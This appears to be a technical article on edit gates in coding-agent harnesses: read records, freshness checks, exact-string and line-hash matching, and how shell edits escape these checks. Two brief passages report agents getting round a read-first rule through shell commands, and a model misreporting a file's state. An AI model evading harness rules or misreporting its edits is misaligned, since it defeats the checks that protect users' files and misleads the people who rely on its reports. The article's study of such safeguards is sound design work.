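# Edit gates in coding agents: refusing edits to unread files, edits that fail syntax checks, and edits blocked by hooks

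## How a coding agent edits a file, and where an edit can be refused

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools to list directories, read and change files, and run tests, continuing until it has no more calls to make. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the tool calls in that text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, sandboxes, memory, validators and permission boundaries among the harness's parts.

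Many harnesses also reject some of the model's proposed edits. An edit gate is a check in the harness that stops an edit from taking effect unless a condition is met, such as that the agent has read the file or that the changed file still parses. Edit gates are usually meant to stop blind edits, which are changes to a file whose current contents the agent has not seen in the session. In *KISS Sorcar*, which describes an agent he built, Sen (2026) judges that wrong assumptions about a file's current contents are the most common source of the bugs that agents introduce.

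### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools with their arguments, and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message for the user, which ends the turn, or emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for example, a shell command and the directory to run it in). If the model emits a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One user request can take many rounds.

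A tool call is therefore only a request. Nothing on disk changes until the harness acts on it, and the harness can return an error message instead of a result. Either way, the model receives text after its call. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental harness that returns every tool error to the model as text, so that a failed action doesn't crash the loop and the model can try something else. The model's only information about a file is also text, which the harness has put into the prompt. Beyond that, the model can only extrapolate from its training data.

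Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a complete exchange in its documentation for a text editor tool. A user reports a syntax error in `primes.py`. The model first calls the tool's `view` command with the file's path, and the harness returns the text with numbered lines. Line 19, which opens a loop, is missing its colon. The model then calls `str_replace`, giving the faulty line as the old text and the same line with a colon as the new text. The harness makes the change and reports that it replaced text at exactly one location. Whoever builds the application writes the code that performs the replacement, and most edit gates are in that code.

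### Four ways to change a file, and the shell

Editing tools differ in what the model has to write down, and this settles how much the harness can compare with the file before it changes anything. Four formats are common:

- Replace a range of lines. The model gives line numbers and new text. The harness has almost nothing to compare, since most files have a line 40, whatever stands on it.
- Replace an exact string. The model quotes the old text and supplies the new. If the quoted text does not occur in the file, the edit cannot apply.
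- Apply a patch. The model writes a diff, in which a minus sign marks each removed line and a plus sign each added one, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. A patch program can compare the removed and unchanged lines with the file.
- Overwrite the whole file. The model writes out the complete new contents. This always applies, and anything the model left out is gone.

Language models handle line numbers badly. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested the widely used unified diff format with a patch tool that skipped the usual consistency check and relied on line numbers alone. Models using it were far less accurate than models that wrote out the full code, even when the input included explicit line numbers. Quoting the text to be replaced works better, and developers seem to have discovered this independently. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of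 13 open-source coding agents and found that five used exact-string replacement. He attributes this convergence to the method's greater reliability. No format suits every model, though. Aider, one of the agents he compared, has 13 edit formats and chooses one based on the model in use.

A model that overwrites a long file by reproducing it from memory may drop part of it. Sen addresses this risk in the prompt, which tells the model to use the write tool only for new files and the edit tool for small changes. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) addresses it in code, with a write tool that refuses to overwrite existing files and directs the model to the edit tool.

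Most agents can also run shell commands, which can make all the kinds of edits described above. `sed -i` rewrites lines in place, a redirection replaces a whole file, and a short script can make any other change. mini-swe-agent, the deliberately minimal agent in Rombaut's comparison, has a shell as its only tool. Shell edits are hard for the harness to supervise because it may be impossible to predict from a command's text how it will affect files. The harness of Fan and colleagues refuses some dangerous commands, such as `rm -rf` and `sudo`, but it does not track which files a command has touched, and its checks on edits do not cover changes made through the shell.

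That gap is sizable. Even with a full set of file tools available, Mistral-Medium-3.5, one of the four models that Fan and colleagues tested, sent 40.4% of its workspace actions through the shell when repairing bugs in repositories and 71.9% on command-line tasks. Those shares include test runs and searches as well as edits.

### One blind edit, three harnesses

Suppose a user asks an agent to let web requests run for 60 seconds instead of 30. The setting is in `config.yaml`, which contains these lines:

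```yaml
database:
  timeout: 30
server:
  request_timeout_ms: 30000
```

Suppose an agent tries to edit a configuration file it has never opened. Many such files have a key called `timeout`, so the model sends the harness a request, based on a guess, to replace the string `timeout: 30` with `timeout: 60`.

A harness with no gate on unread files searches for the string, finds it exactly once, under `database`, replaces it, and returns a success message. The database timeout has now doubled, web requests still fail after 30 seconds, and the file is still valid YAML. The model receives only the success message, so it will probably tell the user that the change is in place. If the model had quoted a key that occurs nowhere in the file, the replacement would have failed and left the file unchanged, and the error would have given the model a reason to look at the file. Edits made through the shell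 lack even that protection, because a `sed` substitution whose pattern matches nothing ends without an error.

The prompt could also tell the model to read every file before editing it. If the model complies, it sees both keys and very likely picks the right one. If it doesn't, the harness behaves as before, because the instruction doesn't change how the edit tool works.

Sen's figures on how often models comply are not encouraging. His prompt includes the rule that the agent must read a file before changing it, marked as non-negotiable, but his figures are for a related rule, that the agent's first tool call must read a project file named `SORCAR.md`. With an early wording, the agent did so 46% of the time. A more imperative wording did better in integration tests, but when Sen reviewed 91 real tasks, the agent had never read the file in 92% of them. It had found ways around the rule, such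 as printing the file with the shell's `cat` command instead of the read tool, or bundling the read with other commands. Adding explicit prohibitions raised compliance to 100%, but this was again measured in integration tests, where the previous wording had also done better than it did in real tasks. These results show that compliance can be much higher in tests than in use, but they come from one developer's record of one agent, and reading a project's instruction file is a different habit from reading a file before changing it.

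With a gate, the edit tool first looks up `config.yaml` in its read record, the harness's list of the files the agent has read. Because there is no entry, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error with the instruction to read it first. The model reads the file, finds that the server's limit has a different name and is in milliseconds, and submits an edit that changes `request_timeout_ms: 30000` to `request_timeout_ms: 60000`. The gate adds one refused call and one read. It guarantees that the file's text was in the model's context before the tool applied the edit, but not that the model chose the right key.

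### Where a harness can refuse

An edit can first be refused before the edit tool runs. A pre-tool hook is a script that the user sets up and the harness runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments and can block the call. Anthropic's tools reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists hooks alongside permission rules, which allow or deny a tool on given paths without a script. A hook could protect `config.yaml` by its path, but it would then block the correct edit as well as the wrong one unless its author also wrote code to track what the agent had read.

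The tool itself is better placed to make that distinction because it can check both the harness's records and the current file. Fan and colleagues' edit tool refuses to edit a file that the agent has not read in full during the session, or that something else has changed since the agent read it. It detects such changes by comparing hashes of the file's contents. It also requires the quoted text to match the file byte for byte. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a freshness test that instead compares the file's modification time with the time of the agent's last read.

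Harnesses differ in how strictly they apply such conditions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code used to refuse every edit to an unread file, but since version 2.1.208 it has let newer models make such an edit if the quoted text matches exactly and only once, and the agent could have read the file without asking for permission. The mistaken edit to the database timeout meets those conditions. An exact and unique match confirms that the quoted text is in the file, but the model may still misunderstand what the text means.

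The last point at which an edit can be refused is after the tool has worked out the file's new contents. A syntax gate runs a linter (a program that checks source code for errors without executing it), a parser or a compiler on the resulting file, and discards the edit if the check fails. SWE-agent, an early research agent, has such a gate. A syntax gate would not catch the timeout edit, because a wrong number under a wrong key is still valid syntax.

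### Instructions, advisory checks and enforced checks

The check at each of these places is enforced, because a program decides whether the file changes. A prompt instruction leaves that decision to the model. An advisory check falls between the two. A program inspects the file, so the finding does not depend on the model following an instruction, but the harness only reports the finding and leaves the edit in place.

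The harness of Fan and colleagues contains all of these. When the model has file tools, the harness rejects an edit to a file the model hasn't read. Its syntax check is only advisory. After the model edits a Python file, the harness runs `ruff` or `pyflakes`, two common linters, or a bare syntax check if neither is available, and appends any problems to the tool result. A file with a missing bracket stays that way on disk until the model repairs it. In one experimental condition, the model has only a shell. The prompt still includes the instruction to read a file before modifying it, in almost the same words, but the harness doesn't enforce it.

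A gate inside the edit tool cannot stop a shell command from writing to the same file. A check may also depend on another program being present. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a check that needs a language server, a background program that analyses code for editors. The harness silently skips this check when no server is running for the file's type.

### The benchmarks

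Most measurements of these checks come from two families of benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench gives an agent a code repository and a real GitHub issue, and counts the task as resolved if the agent's final patch passes the task's tests. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers have checked. Both subsets use only Python. Terminal-Bench gives an agent end-to-end tasks in a command-line environment, and version 2.1 has 89 tasks.

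Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the result on one task changes the score by more than a percentage point. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once per task and report that many of the differences they found on the benchmark were not statistically significant.

A resolve rate measures the whole agent, model and harness together, which is why Rombaut left benchmark scores out of his comparison. Holding the model fixed does not fully isolate the effect of a read gate. When Fan and colleagues removed the file tools and left only the shell, they also removed the read gate, the linter reports and the instructions for using the tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the resolve rate rose for one of their models and fell for the other three, but neither change can be attributed to the gate.

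## Refusing edits to files the agent has not read

A gate on unread files depends on the harness's record of which files the agent has read. The read tool adds an entry for each file, and the editing tools check for that entry before changing a file on disk. Fan and colleagues publish the prompts and tool descriptions of their experimental harness, so readers can trace how its gate works from start to finish.

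Three of the harness's tools handle file contents. `read_file` returns text with line numbers, `edit_file` replaces an exact string, and `write_file` creates a file or overwrites one. The system prompt and all three tool descriptions include the rule that the agent must read an existing file before changing it, so the rule is in the model's context from the first turn. The gate only blocks a change when the model does not follow the rule or is wrong about what it has already read.

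### How the record works

This pseudocode condenses the tool descriptions, with paraphrased error messages:

```
record = {}                  # path -> (hash of contents, full read?)

read_file(path, offset = 1, limit = 2000):
    text = contents of path
    full = (offset == 1) and (limit >= number of lines in text)
    record[path] = (hash(text), full)
    return the requested lines, numbered

edit_file(path, old_text, new_text, replace_all = false):
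    if path does not exist:          error "use write_file"
    require_full_read(path)
    n = number of times old_text occurs in path
    if n == 0:                       error "text not found"
    if n > 1 and not replace_all:    error "text is not unique"
    save(path, contents with old_text replaced by new_text)

write_file(path, content, overwrite = false):
    if path exists:
        if not overwrite:            error "use edit_file or set overwrite"
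        require_full_read(path)
    save(path, content)

require_full_read(path):
    if record has no full read of path:
        error "read the whole file first"
    if hash(contents of path) != recorded hash:
        error "file has changed, read it again"

save(path, text):
    write text to path
    record[path] = (hash(text), full = true)
    return a diff of the change
```

In the `config.yaml` example, after the refusal, the agent calls `read_file` with the default arguments, which cover lines 1 to 2,000. The file has only four lines, so the harness stores a hash of its contents and marks the read as full. The corrected edit then passes.

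After saving the edit, the harness stores a hash of the new contents and again marks the file as fully read, because the model has received the old text and supplied the change. The agent can then edit the file again without rereading it, unless something else changes it first. The harness also marks any file the agent creates as fully read, since the model wrote every line.

The pseudocode leaves out two other checks. The harness rejects any path outside the project folder before it checks the record, and after the record check it may ask the user to approve the change. The agent must therefore read the full file before editing it, but the edit can still be refused.

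Entries have to last as long as the session, which can fail when a user closes a session and resumes it later. A copy of Claude Code's changelog on Claude Fast lists a fix in version 2.0.15, from October 2025, for a bug that made the agent reread files it had created earlier in a resumed session.

Records also take up memory if they hold more than a hash. Claude Code's cache for file edits used to keep up to 1,000 complete files. Anthropic limited this cache to 16 MB in July 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

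The order of the checks determines which error the model receives. Southbridge Research's *File Editing AI Assisted Code Modification* reconstructs the sequence in a strict version of Claude Code's edit tool. The harness first checks that the agent has read the file and that the file hasn't changed since. It then looks for the quoted string, counts the matches and confirms that the edit would change something. If the string search came first, a model that guessed the string wrongly would receive only a missing-string error and might guess again. With the read check first, it receives an error for the actual problem, which is that it hasn't read the file.

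### What counts as a read

Fan and colleagues' harness lets an agent edit a file only after a full read, which must start at line 1 and have a limit that covers the whole file. The harness records any other read as partial. A default call returns the first 2,000 lines, so the agent still can't edit a 3,000-line file after making one. A second call for the remaining 1,000 lines is also partial because it starts at line 2,001, even though the agent has now received the entire file. To edit the file, the agent has to request all 3,000 lines in a single call.

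Fan and colleagues do not specify whether a partial read replaces an earlier full read in the record, but in the pseudocode it does. An agent that rereads lines 40 to 60 of a file it has already read in full would therefore have to read the whole file again before editing it. A more careful implementation would keep the record of the full read as long as the file's hash still matched.

Viewing a file in other ways, such as searching it for matching lines, does not update this record. An agent that prints a file with the shell's `cat` command has the text in its context but still cannot use `edit_file` on it. If a file exceeds a configured size, `read_file` returns an error that suggests using `head` or `sed` in the shell instead. Because shell reads do not count, the agent can never use `edit_file` on such a file and can only change it through the shell, where the gate does not apply.

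Claude Code accepts more kinds of reads. According to Anthropic, viewing a file in the shell satisfies the requirement if the command is `cat`, `nl`, `bat`, `head`, `tail`, `sed -n` with a range of lines, or a search command such as `grep` or `rg`. The command must name a single file and use no pipes or redirects. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) lists `grep`, `egrep` and `fgrep` as new additions. When the agent views a file in one of these ways, the harness also loads any project instructions that apply to that file.

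| How the agent gets the text | Fan and colleagues | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Read tool, whole file in one call | Counts | Counts |
| Read tool, first page of a long file | Does not count | Does not count |
| `cat` on one file | Does not count | Counts |
| `grep` on one file | Does not count | Counts |
| `cat` piped into another command | Does not count | Does not count |
| The agent created the file | Counts | Counts |

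Claude Code's rules for partial views are hard to reconcile. When a file is too long for the Read tool, the tool returns the first page with a notice that the view is partial, and this read does not satisfy the read requirement. But `head` and `grep` do satisfy it, even though `head` prints ten lines by default and `grep` may print only one. Meeting the requirement with `grep` shows only that the agent has seen part of the file. That may be enough for an edit to the matching line, but it is weak protection when the edit depends on the surrounding code.

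Any fixed list of commands also leaves out tools that its designers did not anticipate. For example, rtk, a command-line program that shortens the output of common commands to save tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), has its own command for reading files. When an agent used this command instead of the standard read tool, it received the text, but the read record stayed empty. The record tracked which tool delivered the text, which is only a proxy for whether the model has it. The agent had to read the file again before it could edit, so using rtk increased the amount of text in the context instead of reducing it.

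### Overwriting existing files

A read requirement matters more for overwriting a file than for replacing a string, because an overwrite includes no old text for the harness to compare with the file. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a test command to `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and scripts. A model that has never opened the file can write a complete, plausible `package.json` that includes the new command. This would erase the user's own dependencies and settings but still leave a valid file.

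In Fan and colleagues' harness, an agent can overwrite an existing file only if it sets `overwrite=true` and has read the file in full. The flag prevents an agent from accidentally destroying an existing file when trying to create a new one with the same name. When the overwrite is intentional, the full read ensures that the agent has seen the contents it is replacing. Fan and colleagues say the rule is meant to prevent the silent loss of the user's changes.

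The full read should also make a model less likely to rebuild a file from memory. Models are trained on a great deal of public code, so a model may be able to reproduce much of a well-known file, but in an older version that lacks the project's later changes. After a full read, the model can at least copy from the current text.

OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, splits the protection between the prompt and the tools. Its safety measures form five layers, which work independently so that a failure in one does not disable the others. The first layer, instructions in the prompt, includes the rule to read a file before editing it. The fourth, validation inside the tools, includes the check for outdated reads. Because overwriting is ruled out, an edit to an unread file through the file tools can replace the wrong string, but it cannot discard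 the rest of the file unless the model quotes that text too.

Crush, another open-source terminal agent, has a write tool that can overwrite existing files. Its source code on git.secluded.site includes a check that the file hasn't changed since the agent last read it. Such a check can also cover unread files if the harness treats an existing file with no recorded read as last read at time zero. The file then counts as changed, and the agent has to read it first.

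Anthropic has relaxed its rules in two steps. In July 2026, version 2.1.208 of Claude Code let newer models edit unread files on the conditions described earlier. Version 2.1.228, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.228* (2026) dates to 11 August, extended this to overwriting. A newer model can now overwrite an unread file if the Read tool is available and reading the file would not require the user's permission. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read a file before editing or overwriting it. In the release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228* reproduces, Anthropic presents the second step as bringing the write tool into line with the edit tool.

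With newer models, overwriting an unread file is riskier than editing one. An edit still requires the quoted text to match the file, but none of the remaining conditions for an overwrite check the model's assumptions about the file against its contents. An overwrite could again delete the user's dependencies from `package.json`. The main protection is that the model will normally choose the edit tool for a partial change, as Anthropic's documentation describes.

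There are reasonable arguments for the relaxation. Some overwrites make the old contents irrelevant, such as regenerating a program's output file, and reading thousands of lines first would be wasteful. If newer models rarely overwrite files blindly, most refusals would add an extra round without preventing any damage, but the release note contains no figures on how often they do so.

As an exception to the relaxed rule, Claude Code still requires every model to properly read a file it has seen only in part before overwriting it. This seems odd, because a newer model that has received the first page of a long file cannot overwrite it, while one that has received nothing can. The exception exists possibly because a model with only the first page in its context may mistake it for the whole file and write back only that page. Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output, also require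 the read on every model.

Developers who build their own agent on Anthropic's API get no read gate unless they write one. The steps that Anthropic's *Text editor tool* lists for replacing text don't involve a record of which files the agent has read. A developer could build that record from the tool's `view` command, but since `view` can return a range of lines, they would have to decide what counts as a full read.

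### What an entry in the record proves

An entry in the read record shows at most that the harness once delivered the file's text to the model, which may not have understood it. In Fan and colleagues' harness, even the delivery may be incomplete. The harness cuts tool results to 24,000 characters but decides whether a read is full from the starting line and the line limit. If a file has 1,000 lines of 40 characters each, a default call covers every line, so the harness records the file as fully read, but the model receives at most 60% of the text. The agent could see the whole file by reading it in shorter pages, but the harness does not count those reads as permission to edit. This problem is inferred from two settings that Fan and colleagues describe separately, and a low enough size limit on `read_file` would prevent it. Claude Code addresses the problem with a rule that reads cut short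 do not count.

Text can also disappear from the context after the model has received it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so harnesses shorten the history of long sessions. In the fullest setup Fan and colleagues tested, this starts when the history reaches 60% of the usable window. The harness then replaces long tool results from the middle of the session with stubs containing the number of lines and characters removed and a suggestion to read the file again. If the history still exceeds 85% of the window, the harness has the model summarise the oldest part. The summary covers which files the agent has examined or changed, but not their full text.

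Nothing in the published design removes a file's entry from the read record when this happens, and entries survive from turn to turn. The following sequence should therefore be possible. It is an inference from the design, and Fan and colleagues do not report such a case:

1. Early in a session, the agent reads `billing.py` in full, and the harness records a full read.
2. The agent works on other files for forty turns. The history passes the 60% mark, and the harness replaces the text of `billing.py` with a stub.
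3. The model calls `write_file` with `overwrite=true` and supplies a complete new version of `billing.py`, reconstructed from its own earlier remarks about the file.
4. The harness finds a full read in the record. The hash matches, because nothing has changed the file since. The harness saves the new version.

The agent has now rebuilt a file from memory, which the gate exists to prevent, yet it has met every condition of the gate. Using `edit_file` would be less risky here because the model would have to quote the old text exactly, and a misremembered line would produce an error. A harness could close the gap by deleting a file's entry whenever it removes the file's text from the context. The agent would then have to read some files again, as the stub already suggests.

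How often models act on removed text is unknown, but Fan and colleagues measured how often models asked for it back. In 36 of the 64 settings that had a tool for returning removed output, no model used it. Models called the tool an average of 0.54 times per task with the smallest context window (32,000 tokens) and 0.007 times with the largest (128,000 tokens). These counts exclude cases in which a model read the file again, so they don't show that models were working from memory.

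Reading a file again only helps if the read tool returns the text. Claude Code's Read tool used to return a stub when the agent requested a file that had not changed since its last read. The stub saved tokens, but if the harness had removed the earlier copy from the context, the model would have had no text to work from. Anthropic removed the stub in November 2026, and a repeated read now returns the file's contents. The changelog entry gives no reason, so it is unclear whether missing text had caused problems.

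### Callers, tests and other files

The gate applies only to the file named in the tool call. Suppose `pricing.py` contains a function `discount(price, rate)`, which returns `price * (1 - rate)`. The agent reads the whole file and swaps the two parameters to match the order used elsewhere in it. The harness accepts the edit. But `invoice.py`, which the agent has never opened, still calls `discount(100, 0.2)`, which now returns -19.8 instead of 80. A test that passes the arguments in the old order will fail if someone runs it, but the agent hasn't read the tests either.

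A harness that required the agent to read the callers too would have to work out which files depend on the one being edited. Language servers can do this for many programming languages. Claude Code has a tool that uses a language server to find all references to a function or variable, but the tool is inactive until the user installs a plugin for the language, and the model decides whether to call it. The checks that Anthropic lists for the edit tool do not use this tool.

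A strict rule about callers could also fill the context window before the agent had changed anything, because a widely used function may have hundreds of callers and the agent would have to read every calling file in full. A search that prints only the lines with the calls would often be enough, but Fan and colleagues' harness does not count a search as a read, and Claude Code counts one only if it is a shell search of a single file.

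### The missing experiment

No study appears to have removed only the read requirement from a harness. Fan and colleagues removed it together with the file tools.

A direct test would give the same models the same tools and prompts, with and without the refusal. It would need to count blind edits, lost content and additional reads as well as resolved tasks, since a benchmark's tests may not cover the part of a file that an agent has destroyed. Comparing results from before and after Anthropic relaxed the rule would not isolate the rule's effect, because releases bundle many changes. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026), the version that first let newer models edit unread files also changed how the harness reports denied permissions to the model, which could affect what an agent does after a refusal.

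## Refusing edits when the file has changed or the quoted text does not match

An agent that has read a file can still be wrong about its contents, because the file may have changed since. The user may have saved a correction in an editor, a formatter (a program that tidies the layout of code) may have rewritten the file, or another agent working in the same folder may have edited it. The read is then stale, and an edit based on it can undo those changes.

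*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, contained repository changes attributed to the user. The figure includes changes made at any point in a session, so only some of them will have made the agent's last read of a file out of date.

An agent can also make its own reads stale. If it runs a formatter in the shell, Fan and colleagues' harness makes it reread each file the formatter changed before using `edit_file` on it. Formatters can also run automatically. Anthropic's guide to hooks shows how to run Prettier, a formatter for web code, on every file that Claude Code edits. If a harness records the file's hash before such a formatter runs, it will refuse the agent's next edit to the file. If it records the hash afterwards, it will accept the edit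 even though the model has never seen the formatted text.

### Comparing times and comparing contents

OpenDev tests for stale reads by comparing two times. After each successful read, the harness stores the current time for that session and file. Before an edit, it looks up the file's modification time, which the operating system normally updates when a program writes to the file, and accepts the edit only if:

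```
modification time ≤ time of read + 50 ms
```

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* explains the 50 milliseconds as an allowance for imprecise timestamps. File systems round modification times differently, and network drives add delays. Without an allowance, a file saved just before the read could appear to have changed just after it. Fifty milliseconds is too little for FAT32, an old file system that rounds to two seconds. If a system rounds up, a file saved at 10:00:00.5 gets the time 10:00:02, and an agent that reads it at 10:00:01 will have its edit rejected although nothing has changed. A harness can avoid this by storing the file's own modification time at the read and later checking whether it is still the same.

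The hash test in Fan and colleagues' harness compares contents instead. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value. Two different texts almost never produce the same value, so if the hash hasn't changed, the text almost certainly hasn't either.

Either test can pass when the other fails. Suppose an agent reads `config.yaml` at exactly ten o'clock. In one case, a formatter changes the file's indentation 30 milliseconds later. In the other, a program updates the file's timestamp five minutes later but leaves the text unchanged.

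| | Formatter changes the text | Program changes only the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the file | 10:00:00.000 | 10:00:00.000 |
| New modification time | 10:00:00.030 | 10:05:00.000 |
| Latest time the test allows | 10:00:00.050 | 10:00:00.050 |
| Agent submits an edit | 10:00:08 | 10:05:20 |
| Time test | Accepts | Refuses |
| Hash test | Refuses | Accepts |

The hash test gets both cases right. The time test's first mistake requires a change within 50 milliseconds of the read, which should be rare. Its second requires only that a program update a file's timestamp without changing its contents. In *The modification date of the unmodified file has changed*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported a batch of unmodified files that all had the same new timestamp. The reply pointed to a known bug in which Cursor reapplied saved edits at startup, updating the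 files' modification times but not their contents. An agent with a time test would have had to reread each of those files before editing it.

The time test also misses changes that come with an old timestamp. If the user restores last week's version of a file from a backup that preserves modification times, the file's timestamp is earlier than the agent's read, so the test accepts the edit. A hash test would catch the change. Hashing requires the harness to load the whole file, but an edit tool has to do that anyway to find the text it will replace.

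Both tests apply to the whole file, so correcting a typo in line 3 blocks an edit to line 900. The agent usually only has to read the file again, but it may keep retrying the edit if it misunderstands the error.

### Between the check and the write

A file can also change after it has passed the test. Suppose the harness loads a file, confirms that the hash matches, and prepares a new version with one line replaced. Before the harness writes that version, the user saves a change to a different line. The harness then overwrites the user's change, and the tool reports success. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

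The gap is much longer if the harness asks the user to approve the edit, since the user may take minutes to answer. Claude Code therefore checks twice. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, the first check runs before the permission dialog appears and compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read, so that users don't have to judge an edit that is already out of date. Li reverse-engineered version 2.1.88 for *Why Claude Code Forces Itself to Read Files Before Editing Them* and found that the tool checks the contents again immediately before writing. It reads, checks and writes in one synchronous block, so the program does nothing else until the block has finished.

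Another process can change the file between the check and the write, although Li concludes that none can. A synchronous block holds up other tasks in the same program, such as a second tool call, but the operating system can still run the user's text editor on another processor core. The block only shortens the time between the check and the write, probably to milliseconds.

OpenDev has a lock for each file path, so its own threads take turns writing to the same file. Here, too, a program that doesn't use the lock can write at any time. Parallel agents can avoid the race by each working on their own copy of the project. Their changes may still conflict, but the conflicts then come up when someone merges the copies, and version control flags overlapping changes.

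### Quoting as proof of reading

Exact-string replacement also tests whether the model knows the file, because the model must quote the text it wants to replace. If it correctly quotes ten lines, including the comments and indentation, it has almost certainly received them, whether through the read tool, `cat` or a program the harness does not track. A correct quotation can therefore be better evidence than an entry in the read record.

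A matching quotation shows only that the quoted lines are unchanged. Suppose an agent has read `invoice.py`, and the user then changes a function at the top of the file to return euros instead of cents. The agent submits an edit to line 80, which uses the function's result and has not changed. The quoted text matches, so the tool applies an edit that assumes the result is in cents. A hash of the whole file would have revealed the change.

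Quoting works better than hashing when a model bases its second edit to a file on the version from before its first. This can happen in Fan and colleagues' harness, which lets an agent edit a file again without rereading it. The freshness test will pass because nothing else has changed the file, but the second edit will fail if it quotes the old text of a line that the first edit changed.

In an October 2025 report on Cursor's forum, *File editing needs to be more robust*, a user asked models to change two nearby lines in two separate calls, and the models often undid their first edit with the second. GPT-5 failed in all four recorded attempts, one of which took more than five minutes and 260,800 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku also failed in all four attempts and misreported the state of the file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the file between edits and succeeded in all three attempts on the first file,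 but failed twice on a second, shorter file. These are one user's trials, and they used Cursor's `edit_file` tool rather than exact-string replacement.

### When a guess still matches

A model can also quote a line correctly without having read the file, if the line is the same in thousands of projects. Django, a Python web framework, gives each new project a settings file containing the line `DEBUG = True`. The model can ask to replace this line with `DEBUG = False`, and the string will probably occur exactly once. If the developers have added code further down that sets `DEBUG` from an environment variable, the tool will report success but the site will behave as before.

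Requiring the quoted text to occur only once blocks many guesses, because a short, common string is likely to appear several times. Options such as `replace_all` remove this protection. The string `30` occurs twice in the earlier `config.yaml`, once as the database timeout and once at the start of another timeout, `30000`. An edit replacing `30` with `60` would normally fail for this reason, but with `replace_all` it would double both timeouts.

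Exact matching also blocks edits for trivial reasons, such as a missing space, so many developers have made their tools more tolerant. According to Li, Claude Code treats curly and straight quotation marks as equal if the exact search fails. OpenDev is much more tolerant and tries nine matching methods, starting with the strictest. After an exact search, it allows for differences in whitespace, indentation and escape sequences, and eventually looks for matching context around the text. An earlier version with only two methods produced more "content not found" errors than any other part of the system. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that the nine methods resolved the vast majority of failed edits, but gives no rates.

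How much tolerant matching weakens the proof depends on which differences the tool ignores. A model that gets only the quotation marks wrong has still reproduced the rest of the text correctly. But if a tool accepts any block whose first and last lines match, a model that correctly reproduces only the start and end of a function could replace the whole function, including a line the user recently added in the middle. OpenDev reduces this risk by also running its freshness test and by rejecting ambiguous matches.

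It is unclear how often tolerant matching helps. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin logged 134 attempted edits by three models in a self-built harness. Its tolerant matching, which ignored spaces at the ends of lines and some differences between Unicode characters, never took effect. Of the 20 edits that failed, about 11 quoted text that the model had made up, about 8 included line numbers from the display, and one had a stray space at the end of a line. In this small sample, exact matching mostly stopped edits that should have failed. OpenDev's developer, by contrast, found that the mismatches in his logs fell into a few predictable types. Both accounts may be accurate, since a model changing one statement quotes less text than one rewriting a function, and so has fewer chances to misplace a space.

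### Tagging each line with a hash

A newer edit format lets the model prove that it has read a line without quoting it. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, 2026) describes a read tool that prefixes each line with its number and a short hash of its contents. The second line of a file might appear as `2:f1|  return "world";`. To change it, the model refers to `2:f1` and supplies the new text. The edit tool hashes the current second line and rejects the edit if the result is no longer `f1`.

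The tag is hard to guess because it looks random and never appears with that line in the model's training data. A tag of two hexadecimal characters has 256 possible values, so a blind guess is right about once in 256 attempts, and a changed line has the same chance of keeping its old tag. With three characters, the chance falls to one in 4,096.

Tags protect a range of lines less well than a single line. To replace lines 1 to 3, the model gives only the tags of lines 1 and 3. If the user has changed line 2 in the meantime, both tags still match and the edit overwrites the change, unless the tool also checks the lines in between. An insertion near the top of the file changes the number of every later line, so the tool rejects references to those lines even if their text hasn't changed.

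Line hashes suit projects with several agents because they block only edits to lines that have changed. Enki, a tool for such projects, uses them for this reason. In an example from its documentation, one agent reads a line in `auth.rs` that fetches a login token, a second agent rewrites the line, and Enki rejects the first agent's edit because the hash no longer matches. If the second agent had instead changed a distant line, without adding or removing lines, the first agent's edit would have gone through, whereas a hash of the whole file would have blocked it.

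Bölük compared line hashes with exact-string replacement and with the patch format used by OpenAI's Codex. He took files from React, a JavaScript library, and introduced small bugs, such as a flipped true/false value or a missing early return. The agent received a plain-English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. It succeeded if the final file matched the original, apart from formatting. He tested 16 models on 180 tasks, with three runs per task.

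Patches did worst with nearly every model, and line hashes matched or beat string replacement with most. Grok Code Fast 1 improved from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with line hashes. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with line hashes, five points more than with the best existing format. The gains over string replacement are much smaller than those over patches, which many models can't write reliably. For example, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed to apply.

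nwyin repeated the comparison in three programming languages, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each. The table gives the share of tasks solved with string replacement, followed by the share solved with line hashes.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

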